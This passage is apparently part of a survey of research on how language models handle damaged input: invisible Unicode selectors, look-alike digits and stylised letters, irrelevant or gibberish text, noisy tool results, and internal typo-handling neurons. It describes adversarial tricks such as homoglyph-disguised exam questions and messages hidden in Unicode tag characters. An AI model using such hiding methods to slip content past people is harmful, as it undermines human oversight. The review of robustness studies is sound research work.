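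With two As after each letter, "the" becomes "tAAhAAeAA". The tokenizer probably joins each pair of As, because "AA" is a common string. The result would be "t", "AA", "h", "AA", "e" and "AA", where each token is either a letter or noise, and the model can skip the noise without losing anything. The same is true of variation selectors, which seldom share a token with a letter.

With every character in its own token, the anomaly disappeared, as this explanation predicts.

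### Noise and hidden messages

The selectors in UCC-Inj are random and carry no message. Invisible characters can also encode text that people don't see. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* reported in October 2024 that some models had read such messages.

A model copes with invisible characters inserted as noise by ignoring them, but it can read a message hidden in such characters only by using them. A model's score under UCC-Inj therefore doesn't show whether it would notice hidden text.

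### Stylised letters

Look-alike and stylised characters replace the original characters instead of adding to them. Unicode contains bold, italic and script alphabets for mathematics, and people use them on social networks that don't offer formatting. The mathematical bold "𝐰𝐨𝐫𝐥𝐝" takes 20 bytes instead of five and shares no code points with "world".

Altıntaş and colleagues tested stylised characters on their 14 small models, which differ only in their tokenizers. Styling did more harm than any other type of change in their main comparison. It caused an average relative drop of 53%, compared with 15% for noise such as typos and OCR errors in English. Thirteen of the models had drops of between 51% and 61%.

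The exception was the model with XGLM's tokenizer, which lost 11%. That tokenizer converts stylised letters to plain ones before the model receives them, so the model can't represent or produce the styling. The conversion doesn't help with every unusual symbol. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced words with emoji, such as "Japan" with the Japanese flag, the XGLM tokenizer produced only an "unknown" token for the flag. Its model lost 33% in the emoji test, while the model with Aya's tokenizer, which has a token for that flag, lost 11%.

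These models have only about a billion parameters. *TinyAttack* (Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu, 2026) tested five kinds of stylised characters on widely used models. Performance fell by 29 to 92% for open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by 6 to 88.5% for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. The ranges are too wide to give a typical loss, but they show that even commercial models can fail badly on text that looks merely decorative to a person.

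### One look-alike digit

A single look-alike can change an answer if it replaces a number. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, tried to alter discrete mathematics homework so that students could still read it but chatbots would get it wrong. Replacing characters alone usually failed. Many of the problems came from a popular textbook, and ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a familiar one even after the researchers altered nearly all its characters. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from "a nonzero rational number", the models put it back.

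The researchers then exploited this tendency by changing a detail of the familiar problem and disguising the new detail. One textbook puzzle is whether someone with a full 8-gallon jug and two empty jugs that hold 5 and 3 gallons can measure out 4 gallons. They replaced the 8 with a look-alike of 6 that Gemini didn't recognise. A person reads "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons, apparently filling in the number from the familiar version.

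More look-alikes sometimes did less harm. Another problem was to find a formula for the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. With a look-alike 7 in place of the first 1, ChatGPT's reply included a note that some symbols hadn't displayed properly, then solved the standard sum. With look-alike 7s in place of all the 1s, ChatGPT read each of them as π, factored out π and worked from there. The repetition seems to have led it to treat the strange symbol as part of the problem.

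A disguised digit also did no harm when its value didn't matter. One problem asks for a grammar, a set of rules that generates strings of 0s and 1s, with twice as many 1s as 0s. The 0 and the 1 are only labels, so a model can replace them with other symbols. But the value of the 2 matters because it sets the ratio. When the researchers replaced it with a look-alike 7, ChatGPT gave a grammar for equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

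Alexander and colleagues report that they fooled both ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 text-only problems, altering about three characters per attempt. ChatGPT took an average of 1.54 attempts per problem and Gemini took 1.67. These figures probably overstate the effect of look-alikes, because the researchers tried further alterations when the first failed and give no scores for the original problems. The smallest number of altered characters was zero, so at least one wrong answer required no look-alike.

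Some of the failures were also minor. In one problem, the student has to prove or disprove that the product of 7x and y is irrational when x is a nonzero rational number and y is irrational. When a look-alike character replaced the 7, ChatGPT proved the statement for xy. The statement is true in both cases, and a student only needs to add that 7x is also a nonzero rational number to complete the proof. The jug puzzle is better evidence, because the model solved it for the wrong amount of water.

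### Protecting exam questions

Zhuo and colleagues proposed UCC-Inj to discourage cheating in online exams. The question looks normal on the exam page, but a student who copies it into a chatbot also copies the selectors. If this works, nobody has to judge afterwards whether a student or a chatbot wrote an answer, which existing detectors do unreliably.

How well it works depends on which chatbot the student uses. 3-Inj makes Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B useless for arithmetic, but a student using DeepSeek-Reasoner would still get about 70% of the answers right. That score comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

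The protection is also easy to remove. A short program can delete every variation selector from an English question, and a student can retype a short question or give a chatbot a screenshot. Look-alike letters are only a little harder to clean up. In *The Lies Characters Tell* (2025), GPT-4o mini replaced look-alikes in tweets with ordinary letters, and the results had an average similarity of 0.96 to the original tweets, where 1 is a perfect match. A disguised digit may survive this cleaning if the model doesn't know what it represents. Both methods may work against the "lazy student" that Alexander and colleagues assume, who pastes the question as it is.

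The extra characters may also affect honest students. Many blind students use a screen reader, which reads text aloud or sends it to a braille display. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode for Accessibility* says that zero-width characters are typically silent in screen readers. This is weak evidence that UCC-Inj would be harmless, because a selector after every letter might still make a screen reader mispronounce a word or spell it out. Zhuo and colleagues report no test with a screen reader, so an exam provider would need to run one before using UCC-Inj.

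Stylised letters cause problems for screen readers. Roselli (2025), in *Don't Use Fake Bold or Italic in Social Media*, recorded six combinations of screen reader and browser at their default settings. Four skipped the stylised words. JAWS, one of the two most common screen readers, announced each letter separately with its case and style, and only Google's TalkBack read the words normally. Roselli (2021), in *Reference*, found that NVDA, the other most common screen reader, skipped such text and that JAWS spelled it out. The disability charity Scope warns that a screen reader may announce a stylised t as "mathematical sans-serif script t".

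Braille output can be just as bad. A reader of Roselli's 2025 article reported that one setup replaced the stylised letters with question marks or error messages, and another wrote an eight-cell code for each letter. An average braille display has 40 cells, so it can show five such letters at a time.

An exam provider could give blind students a clean version of the exam. Pearson, which publishes textbooks and exams, advises web developers to provide a text alternative for special characters that screen readers announce incorrectly. But if the clean text is part of the same web page, other students can copy it. The provider would have to restrict it to students who need it, and those students might then have to disclose a disability to get a readable exam.

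Programming exams would also cause problems for sighted students. A student who copies a variable name or sample input from the question into their code would copy the selectors with it. The program could then fail because of characters the student can't see.

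## Gibberish and irrelevant text among the words

Typos, scrambling and invisible characters change how individual words are written, but junk can also be whole strings or passages between or around the original words. A web page may contain menus and advertisements, a badly converted file lines of symbols, and a long chat old questions unrelated to the new one. The original words stay intact, but the model has to distinguish the relevant text from the rest.

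The baker in the earlier arithmetic problem fills 12 boxes with 4 rolls each and sells 15 rolls, which leaves 33. The answer stays 33 with each of these additions:

| Kind of junk | Example | How a model could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random strings | A baker qzvx fills 12 boxes kk#w with 4 rolls each | It takes a string for a name or a unit |
| Irrelevant text | A lighthouse keeper buys 9 lamps. A baker fills 12 boxes with 4 rolls each | It adds the 9 to the calculation |
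| Misleading text | A baker fills 12 boxes with 4 rolls each. A box can hold 6 rolls | It multiplies 12 by 6 and answers 57 |

Misleading text is different from contradictory text. If the added sentence were "The baker filled 13 boxes," no reader could tell which number was right.

Short irrelevant passages do little harm in arithmetic. Filler text and the arcade story each lowered a Qwen model's score on otherwise clean GSM8K problems by less than one point. Scores fall further when the junk is much longer or resembles something the model should use.

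### Gibberish in the instructions

Strings that look meaningless to people can make a language model produce a particular text. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found such strings for Llama 2 and Vicuna models, though small edits to the strings usually broke the effect.

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, and left the questions clean. To find effective prompts, they had a language model write 24 that seemed unrelated to the task, and a filter rejected any that contained words from the task's subject. They tried the prompts on practice questions, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds of variations, they tested the best prompt on new questions.

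Most of the prompts were readable. One for arithmetic describes an archivist who burns a scroll until a single symbol is left. With prompts like this, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% when asked to think step by step and 68.0% with prompts that a program had optimised for each task. Three smaller models did about as well with such prompts as with the best of the others.

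The gain probably comes from shorter answers. The models could write at most 256 tokens, so long reasoning might be cut off before the answer. With ordinary prompts that encourage reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 47 to 83% of the GSM8K problems, although the older and much smaller Qwen3-4B solved 90.9% in Zhuo and colleagues' tests. With the archivist prompt, which asks for as few words as possible, Qwen3.5-27B solved 92.0%.

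Batorski and colleagues then tested whether a prompt has to make sense at all. They used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with four options each, and told the prompt-writing model to make 65 to 90% of each prompt meaningless, with strings such as "b9#yk-w3". The models' accuracy was:

| Model | Best ordinary prompt | Readable irrelevant prompt | Mostly gibberish prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
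| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

The first column uses the paper's main results. The paper's separate comparison with gibberish lists 28.9% for Llama and 25.6% for OLMo as their best scores with ordinary prompts, but both models scored higher with other ordinary prompts.

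Only Qwen3.5-27B clearly benefited from the gibberish prompts. The three smaller models scored close to the 25% they would get by guessing. The percentages suggest a test set of about 90 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about five points.

Batorski and colleagues conclude that structural constraints can change a model's behaviour without a meaningful prompt. However, the prompts still contained readable orders such as "Pick the mark" and "No extra text", which would shorten the answers on their own. The experiment lacks a control prompt with these orders and no gibberish. If Qwen3.5-27B also scored about 55% with that prompt, the gibberish would have had no effect. Random gibberish that had not gone through the search would be another useful control, because the search keeps whatever happens to work.

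The researchers' readable prompts were much shorter than the optimised ones, so extra length can't explain the results. The readable prompts were also no closer in meaning to the task descriptions than random text was, measured by vector similarity. But a metaphor can convey an instruction without resembling the task. For example, one prompt meant to make models choose option A describes a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the questions with readable prompts of this kind and on 56.7% with gibberish ones, which suggests that it was following the meaning of the readable prompts.

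### Random documents, old chats and on-topic text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer junk. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets on document search, reasoning, tool use and alignment, which here means social bias and attitudes such as a wish for self-preservation. Each question appears on its own and with three kinds of text in front of it: random documents, random chats between other people and a chatbot, and text on the same topic that looks useful but doesn't help. For most datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the on-topic text, and the researchers removed examples that changed the answer or gave it away. The added text was usually more than 12,000 tokens long.

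All seven models in the test write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the relative drops in their average scores:

| Model | Clean score | Random documents | Random chats | On-topic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
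| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

On-topic text lowered every model's average the most. The drop of "up to 80%" that Lee and colleagues emphasise comes from the weakest model with on-topic text, so it is a poor guide to the effect of random text or to how strong models perform.

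The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. With on-topic text, the weakest model's score on a retail customer service test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. That change alone would lower its average from 32.4% to about 7.4%, and its actual average was 6.3%. With an ordinary average, the model's score would fall by 45% instead of 81% with on-topic text, and by 25% instead of 64% with random documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's would fall by 29% instead of 38% with on-topic text.

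Random text still lowered scores considerably on some tests. On the retail test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8% with no added text, 70.4% with random documents and 40.0% with random chats. On questions about self-preservation, its score fell from 84.4% to 53.7% with random chats, but only to 82.5% with on-topic text. An old chat may be harder to ignore than a random document because it has the same form as the conversation the model is supposed to continue.

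Lee and colleagues also argue that random text is enough to make models misaligned. One of their examples is BBQ, which tests whether a model's answers rely on social stereotypes. With on-topic text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%, but with random documents or chats, neither model scored below 84%.

Mixing several kinds of junk lowered scores more than any one kind did, even at the same total length, so length doesn't explain all of the damage. Position matters too. Random chats did the most harm when they came after the question, where a model tends to answer the last message instead of the question. Larger Qwen3 models generally lost less, but the 14B and 32B versions did about equally well.

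### Longer answers and misleading text

Lee and colleagues report that more reasoning makes results worse when the input contains distracting text. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. On clean input, longer answers were more accurate on two tests and less accurate on two others. When the input contained on-topic distracting text, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model.

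The researchers didn't run this comparison with random text, so the result applies only to misleading text. It also doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model may write more because the input has already confused it, in which case stopping it earlier might not improve its answer.

Two other measurements support the idea that misleading text distracts models. Models wrote more when the added text resembled the question, but not when it was just longer. Qwen3-4B's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, were higher on the distracting text when the model got simple arithmetic problems wrong. These weights may show where the confusion lies, but not how it began.

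### Junk from users and tools

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and reading the results. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the messages from simulated customers and to the results from tools. Across 24 models, success rates fell by an average of 20.8%, and noise in tool results generally did more harm than noise in customer messages. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 81% of attempts without noise, 72% with noisy customer messages and 61% with noisy tool results.

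The researchers tuned their noise generator to do as much harm as possible to a strong model while keeping the tasks solvable, so these figures don't estimate the harm from everyday noise. Most of the noise is also something other than junk text, such as contradictory requests, false data and failed tool calls, which leave the model without the information the tool would have returned.

Their category of redundant information comes closest to the baker problem with the lighthouse keeper. These are the success rates before and after simulated customers added irrelevant details to their requests:

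| Model | Airline | Retail | In-store services | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.2% → 66.7% | 73.2% → 64.8% | 65.0% → 53.0% | 51.0% → 51.0% |
| o3 | 77.1% → 64.6% | 80.0% → 72.9% | 64.0% → 54.0% | 39.0% → 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, non-thinking | 75.0% → 60.4% | 79.5% → 69.4% | 58.0% → 48.0% | 47.0% → 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8% → 41.7% | 57.1% → 51.9% | 59.0% → 49.0% | 41.0% → 50.0% |

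The irrelevant details lowered success in three settings, but 13 of the 17 models tested on deliveries did better with them. Such details shouldn't help, so something else probably differed between the clean and noisy runs. The samples were also small. The airline percentages are consistent with 12 tasks of four attempts each, so a ten-point drop is weak evidence about any single model. Wang and colleagues found that redundant text returned by tools had milder effects than failed calls.

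Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. In most settings, the thinking models as a group lost a larger share of their performance than the others. They suggest that thinking models mistakenly treat noise as important and base their reasoning on it. But the two groups contain different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

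The results are less negative for the seven models that ran both with and without thinking. With tool noise on τ²-bench, five of the seven lost a smaller share of their performance when thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with thinking and 32% without. The effect varied on search questions, where Qwen3-Max lost 33% with thinking and 23% without. These results support a loose relation between reasoning and robustness, but not the claim that thinking generally makes a model more fragile.

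### Is obvious junk harmless?

On-topic junk does more harm on average than obviously irrelevant text, but the random chats in NoisyBench still lowered every model's average score by at least 16%. The topic of a passage is only one clue to whether it matters. A model also has to distinguish requests it should answer from sources it should use, and an old chat can look like either.

There is less evidence about gibberish. The random text in NoisyBench consists of ordinary sentences, and the gibberish in *Spurious Prompts* comes before a clean question. Neither puts meaningless strings between the words of the question, as in "A baker qzvx fills 12 boxes kk#w". A tokenizer may split each string into several tokens, so one string after every word could make most of the input junk. But the real words keep their usual tokens, so they should be easier to read than words with a noise character after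 every letter.

A direct test could compare three kinds of junk inserted after each word of a GSM8K problem: the same meaningless string every time, a new random string each time, or a random English word. The experiments with variation selectors suggest that new strings would do more harm than a repeated one. If English words did the most harm, that would support the idea that junk is more harmful when it looks like part of the text.

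## Reading through the damage or rewriting the text first

A chatbot that receives "A bakre fills 12 boxes with 4 rolls each and then sells 15 rplls. How many rolls are left?" might read through the damage and reply "33" without first writing out a clean version. It might instead rewrite the text first, beginning its reply with "The problem says that a baker fills 12 boxes with 4 rolls each", copying out the rest in correct spelling and then solving the problem.

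An observer can tell whether a model rewrote the text first or read through the damage by checking for a corrected copy in the output before the answer. Cleaning, or normalisation, differs from both because it changes the input before the model receives it. For example, if a program deletes all variation selectors from a question, the model has no damage left to cope with.

Reading through the damage is harder to demonstrate than rewriting the text first. A model that answers correctly without writing out a corrected copy could have guessed or remembered the original question, so it has to beat the score it would get without the damaged text. Some cases are also borderline, because a model that solves the problem step by step will mention the boxes and rolls in the question along the way.

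Rewriting also involves some reading through, since a model can only write "baker" if it has somehow recovered that word from "bakre". The question is whether writing the word down helps any further. One possible explanation is that models cope with damaged text by first writing out a clean copy. This would require that models actually write such copies, that they answer correctly more often when they do, and that the copies cause the improvement.

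### How often models rewrite

Zhuo and colleagues started from this explanation and tested it on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. They sorted each response by whether it contained a correct copy of the problem, a faulty copy or no copy. These are the results with one invisible character after each visible one (1-Inj):

| Response contains | Qwen3-30B: share of responses | Qwen3-30B: right answers | Llama-3.1-70B: share of responses | Llama-3.1-70B: right answers |
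| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A correct copy | 22.4% | 93% | 0.2% | 100% |
| A faulty copy | 44.9% | 28% | 4.8% | 17% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% | 95.1% | 10% |

Qwen3-30B, in non-thinking mode, wrote a copy of the text in 67.3% of its responses, while Llama did so in about 5%. Rewriting is therefore common in some models rather than a general feature of how language models handle noise. Llama's low rate doesn't contradict the explanation, though, because Llama solved only 10% of these problems.

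The figure for Qwen may be too low. Qwen received its instructions in Chinese, and the sorting rules counted a response as having no copy if it went straight to a translation. If Qwen translated the noisy English into clean Chinese and solved that, it did much the same thing as rewriting.

With two invisible characters per visible one, 65.3% of Qwen's responses still contained an attempt to restore the text, but only 1.5% contained a correct copy.

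Qwen almost always wrote a copy when the damage was visible. It did so in at least 99% of its responses to scrambled problems, and in 97% when 30% of the eligible words contained typos. The share fell to 62% when all the eligible words contained typos, probably because too little was left to restore.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that models rewrite less often when the noise is invisible because the text shows no obvious errors. But the model receives variation selectors as tokens like any others, so the noise is invisible only to a person looking at a screen. A more likely reason is that training data contain many misspellings followed by corrections and hardly any text full of variation selectors.

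### Whether copies go with right answers

Zhuo and colleagues report that Qwen answered 49.6% of the problems correctly when it tried to copy out the problem first and 33% when it didn't. The first figure is misleading because it averages two very different groups. The model was right 93% of the time after a correct copy, about its score on clean problems, but 28% of the time after a faulty one, slightly less often than with no copy at all. Two thirds of the copies were faulty, so an attempt at rewriting was more likely to fail than to help.

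Problems that are short and use common words are easier to copy and perhaps also easier to solve directly, so even the 93% doesn't show that a correct copy helps.

The sorting is also doubtful, because Qwen3-30B did it. The model had the original problem for comparison, but it must have misclassified some of the responses to text with typos. When every eligible word contained typos, it classified 16.2% of the responses as containing a correct copy, yet only 3.3% of those responses had the right answer. Qwen solves 94.1% of clean problems, so it should have solved nearly all the problems it had copied correctly. Most of these copies probably contained errors that the sorting missed. The sorting looks more reliable for invisible characters, where it classified 22.4% of the responses as containing a correct copy, because the success rate of those responses matches the score on clean text.

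### Whether the copy makes the difference

Zhuo and colleagues then told the models to remove the meaningless characters before answering. In another version, they gave the models one worked example in which the solution begins with a clean copy. The accuracy was:

| Model and noise | No instruction | Instruction | One worked example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, 1-Inj | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
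| Qwen3-30B, 2-Inj | 4.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3-Inj | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 1-Inj | 10.0% | 16.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 2-Inj | 1.1% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

With the worked example, nearly every response contained a copy, and under 1-Inj Llama solved five times as many problems as before. Its low score without help was therefore partly due to an inability to read the noisy text and partly due to not using an ability it had.

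Without the instruction, Qwen gave a wrong answer and no copy on 21.8% of the problems. With the instruction, it gave a correct copy and a right answer on more than half of those same problems. This is better evidence than the comparison between groups, because each problem is equally difficult with and without the instruction.

However, besides asking for a copy, the instruction tells the model that the text is full of invisible, meaningless characters, which could help even a model that reads the problem without rewriting it. The worked example shows the noise, the clean text and the form of the solution together. To separate these effects, one further condition could warn the model about the noise without asking for a copy, and another could give it an example that goes straight from noisy text to solution.

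*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* comes close to the first of these, though with typos and a smaller model. A prompt that warned Llama-3.1-8B about the noise lowered its accuracy in all four conditions, by 4 to 15 points. So a warning doesn't always help, which makes it a little more likely that the copies themselves helped Qwen. But Llama may not have needed a warning about typos, which are common in its training data, whereas a model may not know what to do with thousands of selectors without one.

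Forbidding copies is another way to test their effect. Zhuo and colleagues did this for typos and scrambled words, where Qwen3-30B would normally write a copy anyway:

| Damage, with share of eligible words | No instruction | Must rewrite | Must not rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled, 30% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| Scrambled, 50% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Scrambled, 70% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
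| Scrambled, 100% | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Typos, 30% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Typos, 50% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| Typos, 70% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

When half the eligible words were scrambled, the model scored four points lower if it was forbidden to rewrite the text first than if it got no instruction, and eight points lower than if it was required to rewrite. The eight-point difference is the fairer measure of how much rewriting helps, because both prompts in that comparison include an instruction about rewriting. That difference is too large to be chance in a test of about 1,300 problems.

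Still, Qwen solved 56.6% of these problems when told not to rewrite the text first. If it obeyed, it didn't need a corrected copy for most of the damage it could handle, and writing one helped modestly. Correcting a few phrases within the solution may have given it some of the benefit of a full copy.

Rewriting the text first didn't help with typos. Zhuo and colleagues count the lightest typo condition as a success, but the difference of about one point could be due to chance. With heavier typos, the model did better when it wasn't allowed to rewrite. The model can recover a scrambled word by copying carefully, but it may have to guess at a word with missing letters. Once the guess is in the copy, the model may treat it as part of the original problem.

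### When a model repairs its own prompt

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* also tested self-repair, in which Llama-3.1-8B itself corrects the damaged prompt. On GSM8K, self-repair recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors but none of the accuracy lost to swaps. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 13%.

The researchers attribute the drop on BoolQ to changes the model made to the passage. Those changes must have contributed, but a model that misread every passage would still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The score was 13%, so most responses probably contained no usable answer, perhaps because the model corrected the passage and then stopped.

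A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, avoided this problem. Its corrections restored the score on BoolQ with keyboard errors to its level on clean text but didn't change the other three scores. Each test had only 100 questions, so small gains could have gone unnoticed.

### Whether whole words prove prior understanding

Under 1-Inj, the word "the" reaches the model as the letters t, h and e with a selector after each. When Qwen copies the problem, it writes "the" as one token instead of three. Zhuo and colleagues found that it did so even when the worked example spelled out its clean copy in single-letter tokens.

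They conclude that the model recovers words internally before writing them, and that the copy only helps it understand the problem as a whole. The first conclusion is right in the narrow sense that the model must have identified "the" by the time it produces that token, since nothing earlier in the output spells the word out.

The observation doesn't show when the model identified the words. It could have recovered every word while it processed the question, or it could have gone back to each group of letters only when it reached that point in the copy. In the second case, rewriting would help the model identify individual words, because it would handle them one at a time with the preceding words already in clean form.

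A whole word doesn't prove that the model understood the problem either. A spelling corrector can turn "bakre" into "baker" without calculating how many rolls are left. Models also produce standard tokens almost all the time, so we would expect them to write "the" as a single token regardless of their internal processing.

Researchers could settle this by letting the model write its copy and then blocking its access to the noisy original. If it still solved the problem as well as before, the copy would contain everything it needed. They could also stop the model before it begins the copy and test whether its internal vectors already encode the intended words.

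### Answers that leave no room for a copy

The clearest evidence that models can read through damaged text comes from tasks in which they have to answer at once. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary definition and had them supply the word. The prompt ended just before the answer, so for "a young swan", the correct next word was "cygnet".

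Researchers kept the definitions that each model answered most confidently, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan". With one typo, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters still gave the right word 86%, 93% and 95% of the time. The models gave the word immediately, so they could not have relied on writing out a corrected copy of the definition first.

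This is an easy test because an inserted character leaves all the original letters in place, and the undamaged words may be enough to identify the answer. But it does show that a model doesn't always need to rewrite damaged text first to cope with it.

### Neurons that respond to typos

If models can recover words without writing them down, they must do it through some internal process. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then thousands of neurons process each token's vector separately. A neuron's activation is a number for how strongly it responds.

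Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to typos. A typo also changes the tokens, so they needed a control for that. Besides the clean definition and the one with typos, they used a correctly spelled version cut into as many tokens as the version with typos. With a as a neuron's average activation on each version, they gave every neuron the score

Δ = a(typos) − max(a(clean), a(recut))

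The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores are the "typo neurons". The researchers then set the output of these neurons to zero and measured accuracy again, with an equal number of random neurons for comparison:

| Model | Text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
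| Gemma 2 9B | clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | one typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | one typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But switching them off reduced accuracy at least as much on clean text as on text with typos. If they only repaired typos, switching them off should mainly reduce accuracy on text with typos. They probably do more general work on words, as Tsuji and colleagues suggest, and activate more strongly when there are typos.

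The results for attention heads are weaker. Some heads spread their attention more evenly over the text when it contained a typo, and the researchers switched off the 1.5% of heads that changed most. In the 27B model, this reduced accuracy on text with typos from 95% to 67%, but switching off random heads reduced it to 33%. A random set can include a head that the model needs for everything, so a single random set is a poor comparison. Still, the result gives no reason to think that larger models depend on heads that specialize in typos.

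Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that fix a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs. They came closer to separating the two by comparing 100 definitions that Gemma models answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that they got wrong. In the successful cases, more typo neurons were active in the layers between about 20% and 40% of the way through the model. The models could plausibly be repairing typos in those layers, but a correlation in 200 examples doesn't establish that they are.

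### Heads that attend to the scrambled word

Chenxi Wang and colleagues use a score called SemRecScore to measure how similar a model's vectors are for scrambled and intact words. To check that the score was meaningful, they compared it with the model's predictions. When more scrambling lowered the score, the model's predicted continuation usually moved further from the one it predicted after the intact word.

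Chenxi Wang and colleagues then measured how much attention goes from the last piece of a scrambled word to all the pieces of that word. The total rose with the degree of scrambling, and much of it came from the same few attention heads each time. In the smallest of their three Llama models, these were two heads in the first layer and three in the last. The pattern was much the same when the researchers blanked out the rest of the sentence.

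These heads could be joining the pieces back into a word. But part of the increase comes from how the researchers measured it. An intact word in their data is one token, while a scrambled word is several, so the scrambled word has more pieces to receive attention. The researchers also didn't switch off the heads, so nobody knows whether the model would read scrambled words worse without them.

Zhuo and colleagues offer similar evidence for invisible characters. Some heads in Qwen3-14B attend mostly to the visible letters even when there are three selectors for each one. But the model solved only 0.3% of the arithmetic problems under that noise, so these heads are not enough for a model to read the text.

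### Repairing the attention and the vectors

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* goes beyond such correlations by changing what happens inside the model. It starts from an effect the researchers call attention diversion, in which damaged words receive a disproportionately large share of the model's attention. With swaps in 30% of the words, this share was 17% in Llama-3.1-8B and 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. In one problem with keyboard errors, the damaged pieces received 67% of the attention in the middle layers, and Llama answered 4 instead of 14.

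The extra attention could distract the model or help it work out what the words are. If it were only a distraction, reducing it should help. The researchers reduced attention to tokens with unusual vectors, and accuracy fell, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. They conclude that the model uses the damaged pieces to reconstruct the words. That is plausible, but the method didn't check whether the tokens were damaged, so it may also have reduced attention to important clean ones, such as numbers.

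A second experiment combined parts of two runs of the same model, one on the clean problem and one on the problem with swaps. The researchers gave the damaged run the clean run's attention pattern, its input word vectors, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered. A negative figure means the model did worse than with the damaged text alone.

| Taken from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
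| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Word vectors | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Clean attention made every model worse, so misdirected attention alone doesn't explain why damaged text hurts performance. The result fits the idea that models read a broken word by combining its pieces, since an attention pattern suited to whole words would deprive them of information they need from those pieces.

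The researchers also claim that neither change is enough without the other. That is too strong for Llama, because clean word vectors alone recovered 56% of its loss (confidence interval 24 to 88%), and both changes together recovered 71% (41 to 103%). The figures for Qwen are almost uninformative, because it had lost only 14 points on 100 problems, so each problem accounts for about 7% of the loss.

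Some of the harm from clean attention may also come from the method itself. The clean and damaged problems have different numbers of tokens, so the researchers had to stretch the clean attention pattern to fit. A useful control would split a correctly spelled problem into unusual tokens and apply the stretched pattern from its standard tokenization. If accuracy fell there too, the stretching would explain some of the harm.

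### Extra features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that researchers train to describe a model's vectors as combinations of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. It has many more features than the vector has numbers, but only a few should be active at a time. If x is the vector, z the list of feature strengths and x̂ the reconstruction, then

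z = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

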